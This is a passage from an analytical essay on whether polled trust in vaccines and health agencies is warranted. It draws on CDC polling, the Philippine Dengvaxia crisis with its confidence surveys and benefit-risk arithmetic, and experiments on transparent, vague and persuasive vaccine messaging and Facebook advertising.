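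Democrats trust the CDC more than Republicans do, about as much, or half as much, depending on the question and the month. O'Neill's question, "To do what?", seems to explain part of this variation. People asked about the agency's "recommendations" may think of Kennedy, while those asked about its "information" may think of the scientists who have worked there for twenty years.

### When the institution itself has changed

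A pollster who asks about trust in the CDC in 2024 and again in 2026 is asking about an agency that has changed in important respects. A woman who trusts any health agency that follows the advice of independent specialists might trust the CDC in 2024 but not in 2026. She has applied the same standard both times, so a campaign to rebuild her confidence would target her when the problem is the agency. Her neighbour might trust the CDC equally in both years because he has never thought about it. Of the two, he is more likely to have unwarranted trust, yet his answer helps keep the score up.

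A fall in trust is therefore good news if the institution has become less trustworthy and bad news if it has become more so, and polls alone can't show which has happened. Kennedy's supporters could say that the new schedule leaves uncertain decisions to parents and their doctors, a description Giubilini and colleagues might like. But the outside evidence mostly suggests that the agency has become less trustworthy. KFF notes that the new schedule makes the United States an outlier among comparable countries, which is suggestive, though an outlier may be right. KFF's list of false or unproven health claims is stronger evidence, because government officials have made or amplified many of them. People who trust such officials less than they trusted their predecessors are probably moving in the right direction, whatever their motives. To find out whether their trust is warranted in the causal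 sense, pollsters would have to see whether it recovers if the agency improves.

The American case also undermines the practice of validating trust questions by checking whether the answers predict vaccination. Krastev and colleagues cite a review which found that trust in government is generally associated with accepting COVID-19 vaccines, except for trust in the first Trump administration. The link depends on what the government recommends. A parent who trusted the CDC completely in 2024 would have had her baby vaccinated against hepatitis B, but an equally trusting parent in 2026 might not.

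## The dengue vaccine crisis in the Philippines

The Philippines had one of the steepest falls in the Vaccine Confidence Index after a new dengue vaccine turned out to be risky for some of the children who had received it. Medical researchers have since estimated how large the risk was and how much illness the vaccine prevented, so researchers can ask how much of the lost confidence the evidence justified. No comparable estimate exists for the CDC.

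### A vaccine that can act like a first infection

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. It kills about 20,000 people a year worldwide, according to *Epidemic of fear* (Fry, 2019), a long magazine report on the crisis. The virus comes in four types. People who catch one type become immune to it for life, but their protection against the other three lasts two years at most. The second infection is usually the dangerous one. In the 1970s the physician Scott Halstead proposed that this happens because antibodies from the first infection fail to stop a different type and instead help it multiply.

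Dengvaxia, a live vaccine from the French company Sanofi, was meant to produce immunity to all four types of dengue at once. It works well in children who have already had dengue. In a child who has never had it, the vaccine can act like a first infection, so the child's first real infection resembles a dangerous second one.

*Safety of a tetravalent live dengue virus vaccine in children* (White, Hein and colleagues, 2026) supports this account. The study examined children in the Philippine province of Cebu who had never had dengue before they received a single dose. Those who developed protective antibodies against only one type had about five times the odds of later falling ill with dengue as unvaccinated children who had still not been infected. Vaccinated children with antibodies against no type, or against several, had no such increase.

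### Warnings before the launch

In July 2015, a medical journal published three years of trial results that gave the first strong hint of trouble. In the third year, vaccinated children aged 2 to 5 were more than seven times as likely as unvaccinated ones to go to hospital with dengue, though the numbers were small. Children aged 9 and over showed no such increase, and Sanofi marketed the vaccine only for that age group.

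But older children are also more likely to have had dengue already. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019) explains that the trials had taken blood before vaccination from only some participants, so the data could not show whether age or past infection made the difference. If it was past infection, a nine-year-old who had never had dengue was in danger too.

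The Philippines approved Dengvaxia in December 2015 and set aside money for it the same month. A council that advises the government on medicines agreed to the purchase on 1 February 2016, but told the health secretary, Janette Garin, that the vaccine's long-term safety still needed to be established. According to a news report in Medical Dialogues, the council wanted a study of how common dengue was in the population, followed by small pilot tests. Later that month Halstead, a former consultant to Sanofi, warned in a journal article that the vaccine could lead to more severe disease in people who had never been infected. Antonio and Leonila Dans, two physicians at the University of the Philippines, and 11 colleagues then sent Garin a letter asking her to wait at least for advice from the World Health Organization (WHO). She met the two physicians the next morning, and the campaign began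 a week later.

The programme opened in schools on 4 April 2016, for nine-year-olds in three regions, with three doses planned six months apart. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that the government was spending 3.5 billion pesos ($76 million) and that Garin called the launch "a historic milestone". The WHO's advisers recommended the vaccine that year for places where at least 70% of children had already had dengue. They had been "very nervous", one of their chairs told Fry, but many people took the recommendation as an endorsement of the Philippine programme.

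### The announcement and its aftermath

On 29 November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine could lead to more cases of severe dengue in people who had never been infected. A new blood test had let the company work out, from samples taken after vaccination, which trial participants had had dengue before vaccination. The press release gave no probabilities and did not define "severe". The government suspended the programme within two days. According to Flasche and colleagues, over 830,000 children had received at least one dose by then. The health department later counted 891,295.

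The party that launched the programme had lost the 2016 election, and its opponents used the news against it. Senators held televised hearings. The public attorney's office carried out autopsies, broadcast them on Facebook, and blamed Dengvaxia for the children's deaths. Prosecutors charged Garin, Sanofi employees, health officials and researchers with reckless imprudence resulting in homicide. All of them denied the charges. The country banned the vaccine in February 2019 (Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues, 2022, *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*).

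Parents began to refuse other vaccines, and some even refused deworming pills. The Philippines had 4,585 measles cases in 2017 and more than 21,800 in 2018. By 19 October 2019, it had recorded 42,612 cases that year, with 566 deaths. Polio also returned in 2019. Too few children had been getting their routine vaccines even before the scare, and this also contributed to the outbreaks.

### A fall of 61 points or of 23

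The Vaccine Confidence Project surveyed Filipinos in 2015, before the vaccine's launch, and again in 2018, when it surveyed 1,500 people. *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) leads with the share who strongly agreed with each survey statement, but it also reports total agreement, and the fall in confidence looks very different by that measure.

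| Statement | Strongly agree, 2015 | Strongly agree, 2018 | Agree at all, 2015 | Agree at all, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important for children | 93% | 32% | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| Vaccines are safe | 82% | 21% | 97.3% | 65.2% |
| Vaccines are effective | 82% | 22% | 97.0% | 67.9% |

Strong agreement that vaccines are important fell by 61 points between 2015 and 2018, but total agreement fell by only 23, because the share who agreed less strongly rose from about 6% to about 44%. Three-quarters of respondents still thought vaccines important in 2018, although someone who saw only the columns for strong agreement might conclude that two-thirds of the country had turned against vaccination. Even measured by total agreement, confidence fell sharply, with the share who did not agree that vaccines are safe rising from under 3% to about 35%.

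De Figueiredo and colleagues later estimated that *strong* agreement in the Philippines fell between November 2015 and December 2019 by 23.0 points for importance, 23.1 for safety and 23.7 for effectiveness. The similarity to the fall of about 23 points in total agreement is a coincidence. The falls in strong agreement are much smaller than 61 points partly because confidence had begun to recover after early 2018, and probably also because the model, which favours smooth curves, evened out some of the collapse. The size of the fall is far from certain, with a range of 7.4 to 37.4 points for importance.

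Vaccine confidence has recovered unevenly since then. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines* reports that in 2022, 83% of people thought vaccines were safe and 87% thought they were effective. Only 71% thought they were important for children, which is lower than in 2018. The COVID-19 pandemic began between those years, so it would be rash to attribute the 2022 figures to Dengvaxia.

### Ten severe cases averted for each one caused

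Sanofi's reanalysis of the trials found that, among participants aged 2 to 16 who had never had dengue, those who were vaccinated developed severe dengue at nearly three times the rate of those who were not. The hazard ratio was 2.87, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 7.61.

The Philippines, however, had not vaccinated children as young as two. For ages 9 to 16 the ratio was 2.44, with an interval from 0.47 to 12.56, so the data are compatible with anything from a halving of the risk to a twelvefold increase. Fry gives the absolute risk over five years as about 4 in 1,000 for vaccinated children who had never been infected and 1.7 in 1,000 for unvaccinated ones. The trials' definition of "severe" also included cases much milder than most parents would have imagined, and no participant died of dengue.

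The vaccine worked very well for children who had already had dengue. Flasche and colleagues weighed this benefit against the harm to never-infected children and estimated that in the Philippines the vaccine would prevent about ten severe cases over five years for each one it caused. Several of them worked for the WHO, which had recommended the vaccine, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Suppose 100 children are vaccinated, 85 of whom have had dengue before, and a never-infected, unvaccinated child has a risk of 1 unit. In the trials, unvaccinated children who had already had dengue had 2.76 times that risk. Vaccination cut their risk by 84% and multiplied the risk for never-infected children by 2.32 (a little less than the hazard ratio, because the calculation uses total cases over the five years).

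| Group | Severe dengue without the vaccine | Severe dengue with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 85 children who have had dengue | 85 × 2.76 = 234.6 | 234.6 × 0.16 = 37.5 |
| 15 children who have not | 15 × 1 = 15.0 | 15 × 2.32 = 34.8 |
| All 100 children | 249.6 | 72.3 |

The vaccine prevents 197.1 units of severe dengue in the first group and adds 19.8 in the second, so it prevents about ten times as much as it causes. Overall, severe dengue falls by 71%. But Flasche and colleagues also estimate that the vaccine caused about 28% of the severe cases that still occur among vaccinated children.

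The ratio depends heavily on the assumption that 85% of those vaccinated had already had dengue, which nobody had checked beforehand. At 70% the ratio would be about four to one, and at 90% about sixteen to one. *Effect of single-dose, live, attenuated dengue vaccine in children* (Ylade, Crisostomo and colleagues, 2024) suggests the assumption was reasonable. Of the 2,996 children it tested in Cebu just before the campaign arrived there, only 10.7% had never been infected.

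The same study casts doubt on another assumption, that one dose works as well as three. Only about 44% of the vaccinated Filipino children received all three doses, and about half received one. In Cebu, a single dose gave no detectable protection to children with no more than one past infection. It reduced hospital admissions by about two-thirds in children with two or more, who were the large majority. Among children who had never been infected, 4 of the 182 vaccinated and none of the 138 unvaccinated went to hospital with dengue. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, and the children were not assigned to groups at random, but the results suggest that the actual benefit was smaller than Flasche and colleagues calculated.

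The calculation also uses the trials' best estimates without their uncertainty ranges. If the true hazard ratio for never-infected children were at the top of its range, the vaccine would have caused nearly as many severe cases as it prevented. That is unlikely, but the true ratio of severe cases prevented to severe cases caused could be well above or below ten to one.

Deaths are even harder to attribute to the vaccine. Flasche and colleagues guess that the ratio for deaths would be similar, but say they cannot validate this. By October 2019 the health department knew of 315 deaths among vaccinated children, 41 of them from dengue. It had not linked any to the vaccine, but it had no clear way to tell whether the vaccine had made those 41 infections worse. Vaccinated children can also get severe dengue because the vaccine failed to protect them, and WHO's *Safety of dengue vaccine in the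 Philippines* describes a review of how difficult it is to distinguish these cases from ones the vaccine made worse. But the added risk in the trials appeared only about two years after the first dose. When the panic began, the first children had been vaccinated twenty months earlier, so the vaccine probably caused few of the deaths then in the news.

A ratio of ten to one is a strong argument for a health ministry but a weaker one for a parent, because the children the vaccine harmed were not the ones it protected. Most dengue infections cause no symptoms, so parents often could not know which group their child was in. Many could have found out through a blood test, though the available tests were slow, fairly expensive and not very accurate. The WHO now recommends testing children first and vaccinating only those who have had dengue.

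### Did the outrage come first?

Larson and colleagues blamed the collapse in trust largely on the reaction to Sanofi's announcement. They wrote that other countries adjusted their guidance, while the Philippines responded with "outrage and political turmoil". In LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, a press release from her university, Larson called the announcement "a spark that fuelled the flames of underlying political ferment". She told the broadcaster VOA that people had seized "an opportunity to jump on the previous government".

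Antonio Dans, Halstead and others replied in a letter to the journal that this reversed cause and effect. They argued that people were outraged because they had lost trust, and had lost it because the responsible parties had behaved badly. They accused the government of rushing the programme and leaving the public out, Sanofi of exaggerating the vaccine's safety, and the WHO of stressing the net benefit in its models and neglecting the children at risk. They also complained that nobody explained how advisory bodies dealt with conflicts of interest. In their view, these parties would have to become trustworthy to restore trust. Dans, Dans and colleagues (2018) had already argued that selective reporting of the trials masked the potential for harm.

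Larson and her co-authors replied that they had never claimed a simple sequence of events. They said that many factors had converged and that they had aimed only to report confidence before and after. They accepted that many of Dans's points might be true but thought those points belonged elsewhere.

Each side also questioned the other's interests or had to declare its own. One of Larson's co-authors, Kenneth Hartigan-Go, had been a health official when the programme began. The letter alleged that Larson had links to Sanofi. She and her co-authors denied having Sanofi funding but disclosed that her research group received money from GSK, another vaccine maker. Dans was working on a flu vaccine trial involving Sanofi, and Halstead had consulted for several vaccine companies. Dans had also campaigned against the programme from the start, and some colleagues say his Facebook post on the night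 of the announcement helped set off the furore.

Two surveys more than two years apart can't show which of these accounts is right, because the launch, a change of government, the announcement, the hearings and the autopsies all fell between them. Some evidence supports Larson's account. Brazil was the only other country to use Dengvaxia in a public programme, and it is not among the countries where de Figueiredo and colleagues report a fall in two or more of the three beliefs. But Brazil's programme covered a small part of a much larger country, and nobody had made its government's haste a public issue.

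Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini (2018), in *Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities*, interviewed 12 parents in Quezon City in November 2017, around the time of the announcement, and held group discussions with 41 parents of vaccinated children in January 2018. In the first round, parents who refused Dengvaxia tended to refuse only that vaccine, because it was new and they wanted more information. In the second round, parents talked about corruption, news reports of deaths, and how little their local health workers could tell them. They mostly felt guilt and regret, with less anger at the government. By then, their distrust had spread to other school vaccines and health programmes. The sample is small and the two groups differed, so the comparison between rounds is only suggestive.

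Larson and Dans may each be explaining a different part of the loss of trust. The warnings, the haste and the late disclosure were good reasons to stop trusting Dengvaxia and the people who approved it. But months of televised autopsies in which children's deaths were blamed on a vaccine better explain why parents refused the measles vaccine. Dans rejected the autopsy findings, and told Fry that the signs the investigators relied on appear in "almost every child who dies".

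### Which distrust the evidence supported

Some of the fall in confidence was reasonable under the causal test of warranted trust. People had believed that Dengvaxia was safe for any child of nine or over, and they stopped believing it when they learned that it wasn't. One parent told Valido and colleagues that she used to accept whatever the health department offered, and added, "Now, no". It was also reasonable for people to put less trust in Sanofi's assurances and in officials who had gone ahead despite their own advisers' doubts.

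The measles and polio vaccines, however, were as safe in 2018 as in 2015. Any fall in trust in them therefore had a cause other than their safety, as in the companion experiment where the gossip changes and the software stays the same. The evidence also did not support the belief, reported by some parents, that Dengvaxia was a poison or that it raised the risk of severe dengue for every child.

Parents who doubted the measles vaccine may have been reasonable to do so. Most had trusted it because the health department recommended it, and the department had just recommended Dengvaxia with the same confidence. When some of a source's advice turns out to be bad, it makes sense to doubt the rest. The evidence for the measles vaccine comes from decades of use in many countries and doesn't depend on the Philippine health department, but parents needed someone to tell them this. Officials interviewed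 by Reñosa and colleagues said that medical staff involved in the dengue vaccination programme often could not speak publicly because of the legal investigations.

The index could not separate these kinds of distrust, because in 2018 the word "vaccines" covered both the measles vaccine and Dengvaxia. A mother who knew the facts, and whose baby was up to date with every routine dose, might well have moved from "strongly agree" to "agree" that vaccines are safe, since one of them had not been safe for some children. Her answer would have been more accurate than in 2015, but it would have counted towards the 61-point fall. The fall therefore cannot be reliably divided into a warranted shift to milder agreement and an unwarranted rise in outright doubt, because people who had come to fear every vaccine a little could also have chosen "agree".

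A few more questions in the 2018 survey would have helped:

- Is the measles vaccine safe? Is the polio vaccine? Is Dengvaxia?
- Is Dengvaxia safe for a child who has already had dengue? And for one who hasn't?
- Out of 1,000 vaccinated children who had never had dengue, how many would develop a severe case within five years?
- How much do you trust Sanofi, the officials who approved Dengvaxia, and your own health worker?

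Respondents would have been following the evidence if they doubted Dengvaxia only for children who had never been infected with dengue, put the risk at about 4 in 1,000, and still trusted the measles vaccine. Those who distrusted all three vaccines equally, or thought most vaccinated children would become severely ill, would have needed better information. If respondents distrusted the officials who approved Dengvaxia, the government would have needed to change how it approves vaccines.

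Such questions would also have been useful before anything went wrong. In the 2015 survey, the Philippines was among the ten most confident countries, months before the government's advisers asked for caution. Parents later told Valido and colleagues that they had known little about the new vaccine and had agreed to it because they trusted the people offering it. A survey in early 2016 that asked parents both whether they trusted vaccines and what they knew about Dengvaxia would probably have found very high trust and very little knowledge.

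## Vaccine messages that raised acceptance, trust or neither

We can't know whether Filipino parents would have refused Dengvaxia in 2016 if the health department had been franker, or whether they would have kept trusting the department when the bad news came. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested similar questions on a small scale. They gave randomly chosen groups different messages about a vaccine, then asked what people believed, whom they trusted and whether they would accept the injection. Most of the researchers did not ask whether each message would have worked as well for a bad vaccine, but their results often suggest an answer.

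### Vague, favourable and unfavourable messages

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested vaccine messages on more than 13,000 people, about half of them Danes and half Americans. The vaccine was fictional, so the researchers could choose its qualities. Some participants read a vague, reassuring message that called the vaccine "sufficiently effective" and its side effects "acceptable", as quoted by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. Others read an openly favourable message that gave effectiveness as 70% and the rate of serious side effects as 1 in 10,000, according to Kerr, Freeman and colleagues (2021) in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*. An openly unfavourable message said, for example, that the vaccine was less effective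 or less safe than a flu vaccine.

| Message | Willingness to be vaccinated | Trust in health authorities | Belief in conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and reassuring | Low | Lowest | Highest |
| Openly favourable | Highest | Higher than after the vague message | Lower than after the vague message |
| Openly unfavourable | Low | Higher than after the vague message | Lower than after the vague message |

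Vague reassurance therefore gained very little. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, willingness to be vaccinated was barely lower after the unfavourable message than after the vague one, and people trusted the authorities less after the vague one. Petersen told Aarhus University that hesitancy after an openly unfavourable message is "reason-based", so officials can still discuss the reasons with people. Kerr and colleagues, who discussed the study three months before its journal publication, point out that it had no group who read no message, which makes it hard to say whether openness raised trust or vagueness lowered it.

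A single summary score would hide most of this. Suppose the unfavourable message lowers willingness from 60% to 54% and raises trust in the authorities from 50% to 56%. The average of the two stays at 55%, so the score would show no effect. A score based only on beliefs about vaccines, like the Vaccine Confidence Index, would fall. But the people who became less willing had just learned that the vaccine was worse than they might have hoped, and a health agency should want them to react to that.

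The vague message would have worked as well for a bad vaccine, since an official could call a vaccine "sufficiently effective" at 70% or at 30%. After the open messages, willingness to be vaccinated depended on the vaccine's stated effectiveness, which is roughly what the causal definition of warranted trust requires. But participants had only the message to go on, and a dishonest authority could have claimed 70% for a vaccine that was 30% effective. Open figures therefore make trust follow quality only if somebody independent can check them. The higher trust in the authorities is open to a similar doubt. Admitting a fault is a sign of honesty, but a deceiver might admit a small fault to hide a more serious one.

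### Trust after bad news

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, added a second step in which the official turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, before the real effectiveness figures were widely known, they asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. For half of them, the representative said confidently that the vaccine was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. For the other half, the representative said that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" bring infections down. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

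Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, although the researchers had expected the confident announcement to do better at this stage. After the bad news, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell further among those who had heard the confident announcement. The difference was *d* = 0.34 for both trust and willingness, or about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had heard the confident announcement would have lost more trust about six times in ten.

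At the end, participants given the confident announcement clearly trusted the representative less, but they were only slightly less willing to be vaccinated (*d* = 0.20), and that difference could be chance. The announcements also differed in several ways at once (the range, the explanation, the softer promises), so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Participants also had to imagine the week between the announcement and the research, so they had no time to forget what the representative had said.

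A poll taken the day after the announcement would have found equal trust in both representatives, but would not have shown that one was about to lose more of it than the other. This suggests a variant of Jacovi and colleagues' test in which researchers change the news people hear instead of the system, then measure how much trust remains. For a chatbot, the news could be that it made a mistake.

But trust can survive bad news without being warranted; it also matters which beliefs change, and after which news. The billboard town kept trusting its X-ray software after missed tumours doubled, when it should have trusted it less. Batteux's participants were right to think less of a vaccine that was 40% effective, whichever announcement they had heard. They also had some reason to think less of the official who had been so sure of 60%. The cautious official's range of 50% to 70% was wrong too,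 but that official had warned that some things might still be unknown. One result fits this account less well. Both groups read the same research, yet belief in the vaccine's effectiveness fell slightly further among those who had heard the confident official. Some of the distrust of the official may have spread to the vaccine, as it did on a far larger scale in the Philippines. Batteux and colleagues did not test how trust changes after a false rumour instead of real news.

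Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger two-stage experiment with 2,165 UK residents in December 2020. Participants saw an estimate of either a hypothetical vaccine's effectiveness or its rate of serious side effects, and some also saw a range around the estimate. In the second stage, the manufacturer reported a result at the bad end of that range. For example, the rate of serious side effects rose from an estimated 2 per 10,000 people to 6.

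Giving a range had almost no downside at first. After disappointing news about effectiveness, people who had seen the range were significantly more willing to be vaccinated than people who had seen only the single figure. After bad news about safety, the difference was in the same direction but not quite significant, perhaps because 6 in 10,000 sounds much like 2 in 10,000. The range mostly did not keep people's ratings of the vaccine itself from falling, which seems reasonable because the vaccine had turned out worse. The study measured belief in the figures and willingness to act on them, but not trust in whoever supplied them, so it supports Batteux's finding on willingness more than the one on trust.

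### When the doubt is false

Sounding less sure does not always help officials. Ratcliff (2024) tested real news coverage of early research on vaccine side effects, rewritten to be more or less hedged. Americans who read the more hedged versions had less favourable attitudes to the vaccines and trusted the scientists less.

More seriously, officials can exaggerate doubt as easily as certainty. In 2025 the CDC replaced its public statement of the scientific consensus on vaccines and autism with one that stressed uncertainty. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) tested the effect of the change. Nearly 3,000 Americans saw different versions of the text, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026). The new version stated that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism (quoted in CIDRAP's *Words matter*). People who read it judged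 vaccines riskier, were less inclined to get recommended vaccinations, and trusted the CDC less.

Oddly, readers lost trust in the agency but still moved towards what it had told them. It was reasonable for them to trust the CDC less, because it had overstated the doubt, but not to fear vaccines more, because the evidence about vaccines and autism had not changed. A poll that combined the two reactions would have shown a single fall in confidence. The CDC's wording would also raise doubts about any vaccine, however safe, because no number of studies can rule out every possibility. Cornelia Betsch, one of the researchers, told the University of Erfurt that uncertainty has to be communicated in a way that matches the actual evidence. Batteux's cautious official did well by that standard and the CDC did badly, though both spoke of uncertainty.

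### Detailed figures and the German ranking

Kerr and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, tested the effect of showing people the evidence itself. In January 2021 they assigned 2,097 UK adults to read one of four texts about COVID-19 vaccines or nothing at all. One text was a table of results from the Moderna vaccine's trial, without the company's name. It gave effectiveness as 95.5% for adults up to 65 and 86.2% for older people. It also reported side effects, including pain at the injection site in 90.1% of vaccinated participants and 18.8% of those who got a placebo. The other texts answered common questions, described the approval process, or explained how the vaccines work.

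None of the texts significantly changed beliefs about effectiveness, worry about side effects, or willingness to be vaccinated. A second experiment, with 2,217 people, tested messages that stated the vaccines' limits and reminded people to keep their distance after vaccination. These messages did not lower willingness to be vaccinated, and some raised belief in the vaccines' effectiveness. But they did not make people more likely to plan to keep their distance.

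This result is reassuring for officials who fear that frank information will put people off vaccination, but discouraging for those who hope to persuade people with it. Animated videos about COVID-19 and its vaccines had more success in a trial with 8,000 unvaccinated people in the UK and the US, described in the British Academy's *Securing the Goalposts on Vaccine Hesitancy* (2022). The videos improved attitudes and increased intentions to be vaccinated. The format and the audience probably both matter. Kerr and colleagues excluded people who had already been vaccinated but not those who had already made up their minds, and they gave no source for the information.

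A table of trial results for a bad vaccine would contain worse numbers. The Cambridge experiments can't show whether readers would have noticed, because every group that saw results saw good ones. Adding a group that saw results for a vaccine that was 40% effective would have helped a great deal. If willingness had stayed the same in that group, the null result would look much less like calm acceptance and more like people not using the figures.

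In a German study, *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024) asked 763 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccination to rank four messages by how trustworthy they seemed. The messages differed in whether they mentioned harms and whether they gave relative or absolute figures. "90% effective" is a relative figure, and it describes both a vaccine that cuts infections from 10 in 1,000 people to 1 in 1,000 and one that cuts them from 500 to 50. Absolute figures include the number of infections with and without the vaccine, so they show how much a person stands to gain.

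| Wegwarth's name for the message | Benefit | Harms | Ranked most trustworthy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontransparent | Relative | Left out | 29.0% |
| Fully transparent | Absolute | Absolute | 28.3% |
| Partially transparent | Absolute | Left out | 23.6% |
| Deceptive | Relative | Absolute | 19.1% |

Participants favoured the transparent message about as often as the misleading one that gave only a large percentage. Their preferences were weak, not far from random choice, which would have put each message first about 25% of the time. Still, significantly fewer participants favoured the "deceptive" message, which makes the benefit look large and the harms small. Among participants who thought officials had left something out during the pandemic, the most common top complaint was the lack of detailed numbers on side effects, yet the message that supplied such numbers fairly earned no more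 trust.

The misleading message would have worked as well for a vaccine with severe side effects, because it didn't mention harms. Ratings of trustworthiness are therefore a poor way to choose between messages. An agency that tested these four on the public and used the highest-rated one would have picked the message that left out the most.

Transparency may at least do no harm to trust. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises a British trial from April 2021 in which people found a balanced account of the evidence no less trustworthy than a persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

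### How 819 advertising experiments measured persuasion

Most vaccine messages reach people as advertisements, with no researcher involved. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) analysed 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram from the first year of COVID-19 vaccination. The 174 public health organisations that ran the advertisements spent $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people.

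The experiments used what advertisers call a brand-lift survey, a tool built to find out whether advertisements improve people's opinion of a product. It works like this:

1. When an advertisement is about to appear in someone's feed, the platform decides at random whether to show it or to put that person in a control group.
2. Later, the platform asks some people from both groups a short question, such as how safe they think a COVID-19 vaccine is for people like them.
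3. It counts each answer as positive or not positive.
4. It subtracts the control group's share of positive answers from the share among people who saw the advertisement. The difference is the lift.

The platform limits the number of answers it collects to avoid annoying its users. An average experiment had 1,861 answers, enough to reliably detect a lift of about six percentage points, but the real lifts were about a tenth of that size. Only 99 of the 819 experiments showed an effect by a lenient statistical standard, and about 82 would have done so by chance even if no advertisement had worked. Most organisations therefore couldn't tell whether their campaign had any effect. Athey and colleagues could detect one only by pooling 1.5 million answers across the experiments.

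| Question | Positive answers at baseline | Average lift (percentage points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you know where people can get vaccinated? | 57.5% | 1.23 | Yes |
| Would people whose opinion you value approve? | 55.6% | 0.81 | Yes |
| Is the vaccine safe? | 50.1% | 0.62 | Yes |
| Is it effective? | 50.5% | 0.45 | No |
| Is it important? | 67.2% | 0.43 | Yes |
| Is the advertiser a trustworthy source? | 36.5% | 0.12 | No |
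| Are you likely to get vaccinated? | 51.7% | 0.10 | No |
| All questions together | 55.7% | 0.55 | Yes |

Athey and colleagues multiplied the overall lift of 0.55 percentage points by the 2.1 billion people reached, which gives about 11.6 million people who gave a positive answer and otherwise would not have. Dividing $39.4 million by that number gives a cost of about $3.41 per person influenced. They also estimate a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination, but this figure is much less certain. It relies on data from American counties, where each additional positive survey answer went with about 0.6 more vaccinations. Athey and colleagues assume that answers changed by an advertisement predict vaccination equally well, and say they couldn't test this. Answers to the question closest to behaviour, which was about getting vaccinated, barely changed.

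Meta, which owns both platforms and sells the advertisements, employed one of the paper's authors, paid for another's work and had previously funded a third's research. The low cost per person is more favorable to Meta than the finding that most campaigns' effects could not be detected individually. Meta has since allowed more answers in some experiments.

A brand-lift survey can't show whether the trust it measures is warranted, because only the advertising varies, not the vaccine. A lift in the belief that a vaccine is safe counts as a success whether or not the vaccine is safe. Some people may have changed their beliefs reasonably because an advertisement gave them good evidence, such as a trial result, but the survey can't distinguish them from people swayed by a picture of a smiling nurse. The biggest lift came from plain information about where to go, which is useful only if it is true.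 The lifts for safety and importance are more troubling for anyone who uses trust scores, because both are among the three beliefs in the Vaccine Confidence Index. An advertiser could raise such a score without detectably changing anyone's trust in the advertiser.

These advertisements seem to raise recall more than belief. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* analysed five campaigns with the same tool. The most memorable campaign raised the share of people who recalled an advertisement by 11.6 points. No campaign raised belief in the vaccines' safety by more than 2.5 points, and concern about side effects did not change significantly.

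### The case for persuasion, and the bill

A good vaccine protects a person who accepts it for a bad reason as well as it protects one who has read the trials. Most people will never read the trials, and in a pandemic those who wait to be convinced may fall ill before they are. Rumours also spread without anyone checking them, so an agency that refuses to persuade the public leaves that to people who are willing to do it.

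Small changes in wording can also persuade people. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* found that adding the words "very low risk" beside the figure for a side effect raised willingness to be vaccinated by 3.0 points. Comparing the risk with that of dying in a motor vehicle raised it by 2.4 points, and doing both raised it by 6.1. The comparison informs people to some extent, since many find it hard to picture a small probability, and it would be less reassuring if the risk were higher. The label is easier to abuse, because whoever writes the leaflet decides what counts as very low.

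Some evidence suggests that advertising changes behaviour as well as survey answers. In *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, doctors and nurses asked Americans on Facebook to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. Phone location data showed that people in heavily targeted counties travelled about 1% less in the three days before each holiday, though just as many left home on the holiday itself. Vaccination seems harder to change. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* found that UNICEF posts had no effect on how many people got vaccinated in Ukraine, India and Pakistan. Many willing people had probably already been vaccinated by early 2022, when the posts ran.

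The case for persuasion assumes that the persuader knows the vaccine is good, as Philippine officials thought they did in April 2016. If the persuader is wrong, a message that works for any vaccine keeps people coming forward after they should have stopped. Persuaders also lose trust once people find out. In Batteux's experiment, the confident official gained nothing at the start and lost more trust at the end. Wegwarth and colleagues cite a case from outside the laboratory. Anthony Fauci, then chief medical adviser to the US president, raised his public estimate of the share of people who had to be vaccinated for herd immunity from 60–70% to 85% in stages. He later explained that the earlier figures had partly reflected what the public seemed ready to accept, which gave people reason to wonder whether he had adjusted other figures too.

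Belief in vaccine safety can fall much further than an advertising campaign typically raises it. The average campaign in Athey's data raised it by 0.62 points, whereas the share of Filipinos who agreed at all that vaccines are safe fell by 32 points between 2015 and 2018, about fifty times as much. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different people different questions and the Philippine collapse had several causes besides the department's assurances.

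Some flaws do less damage. In early 2021, 17 European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over reports of rare blood clots. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* uses a survey of over 35,000 people in 28 European countries from those weeks. It found that the controversy added relatively little to hesitancy, which had been growing since the vaccination campaign began, while trust in the relevant institutions gradually declined. Europeans could, at least in principle, choose other COVID-19 vaccines, and they could see their governments stop using the suspect one.

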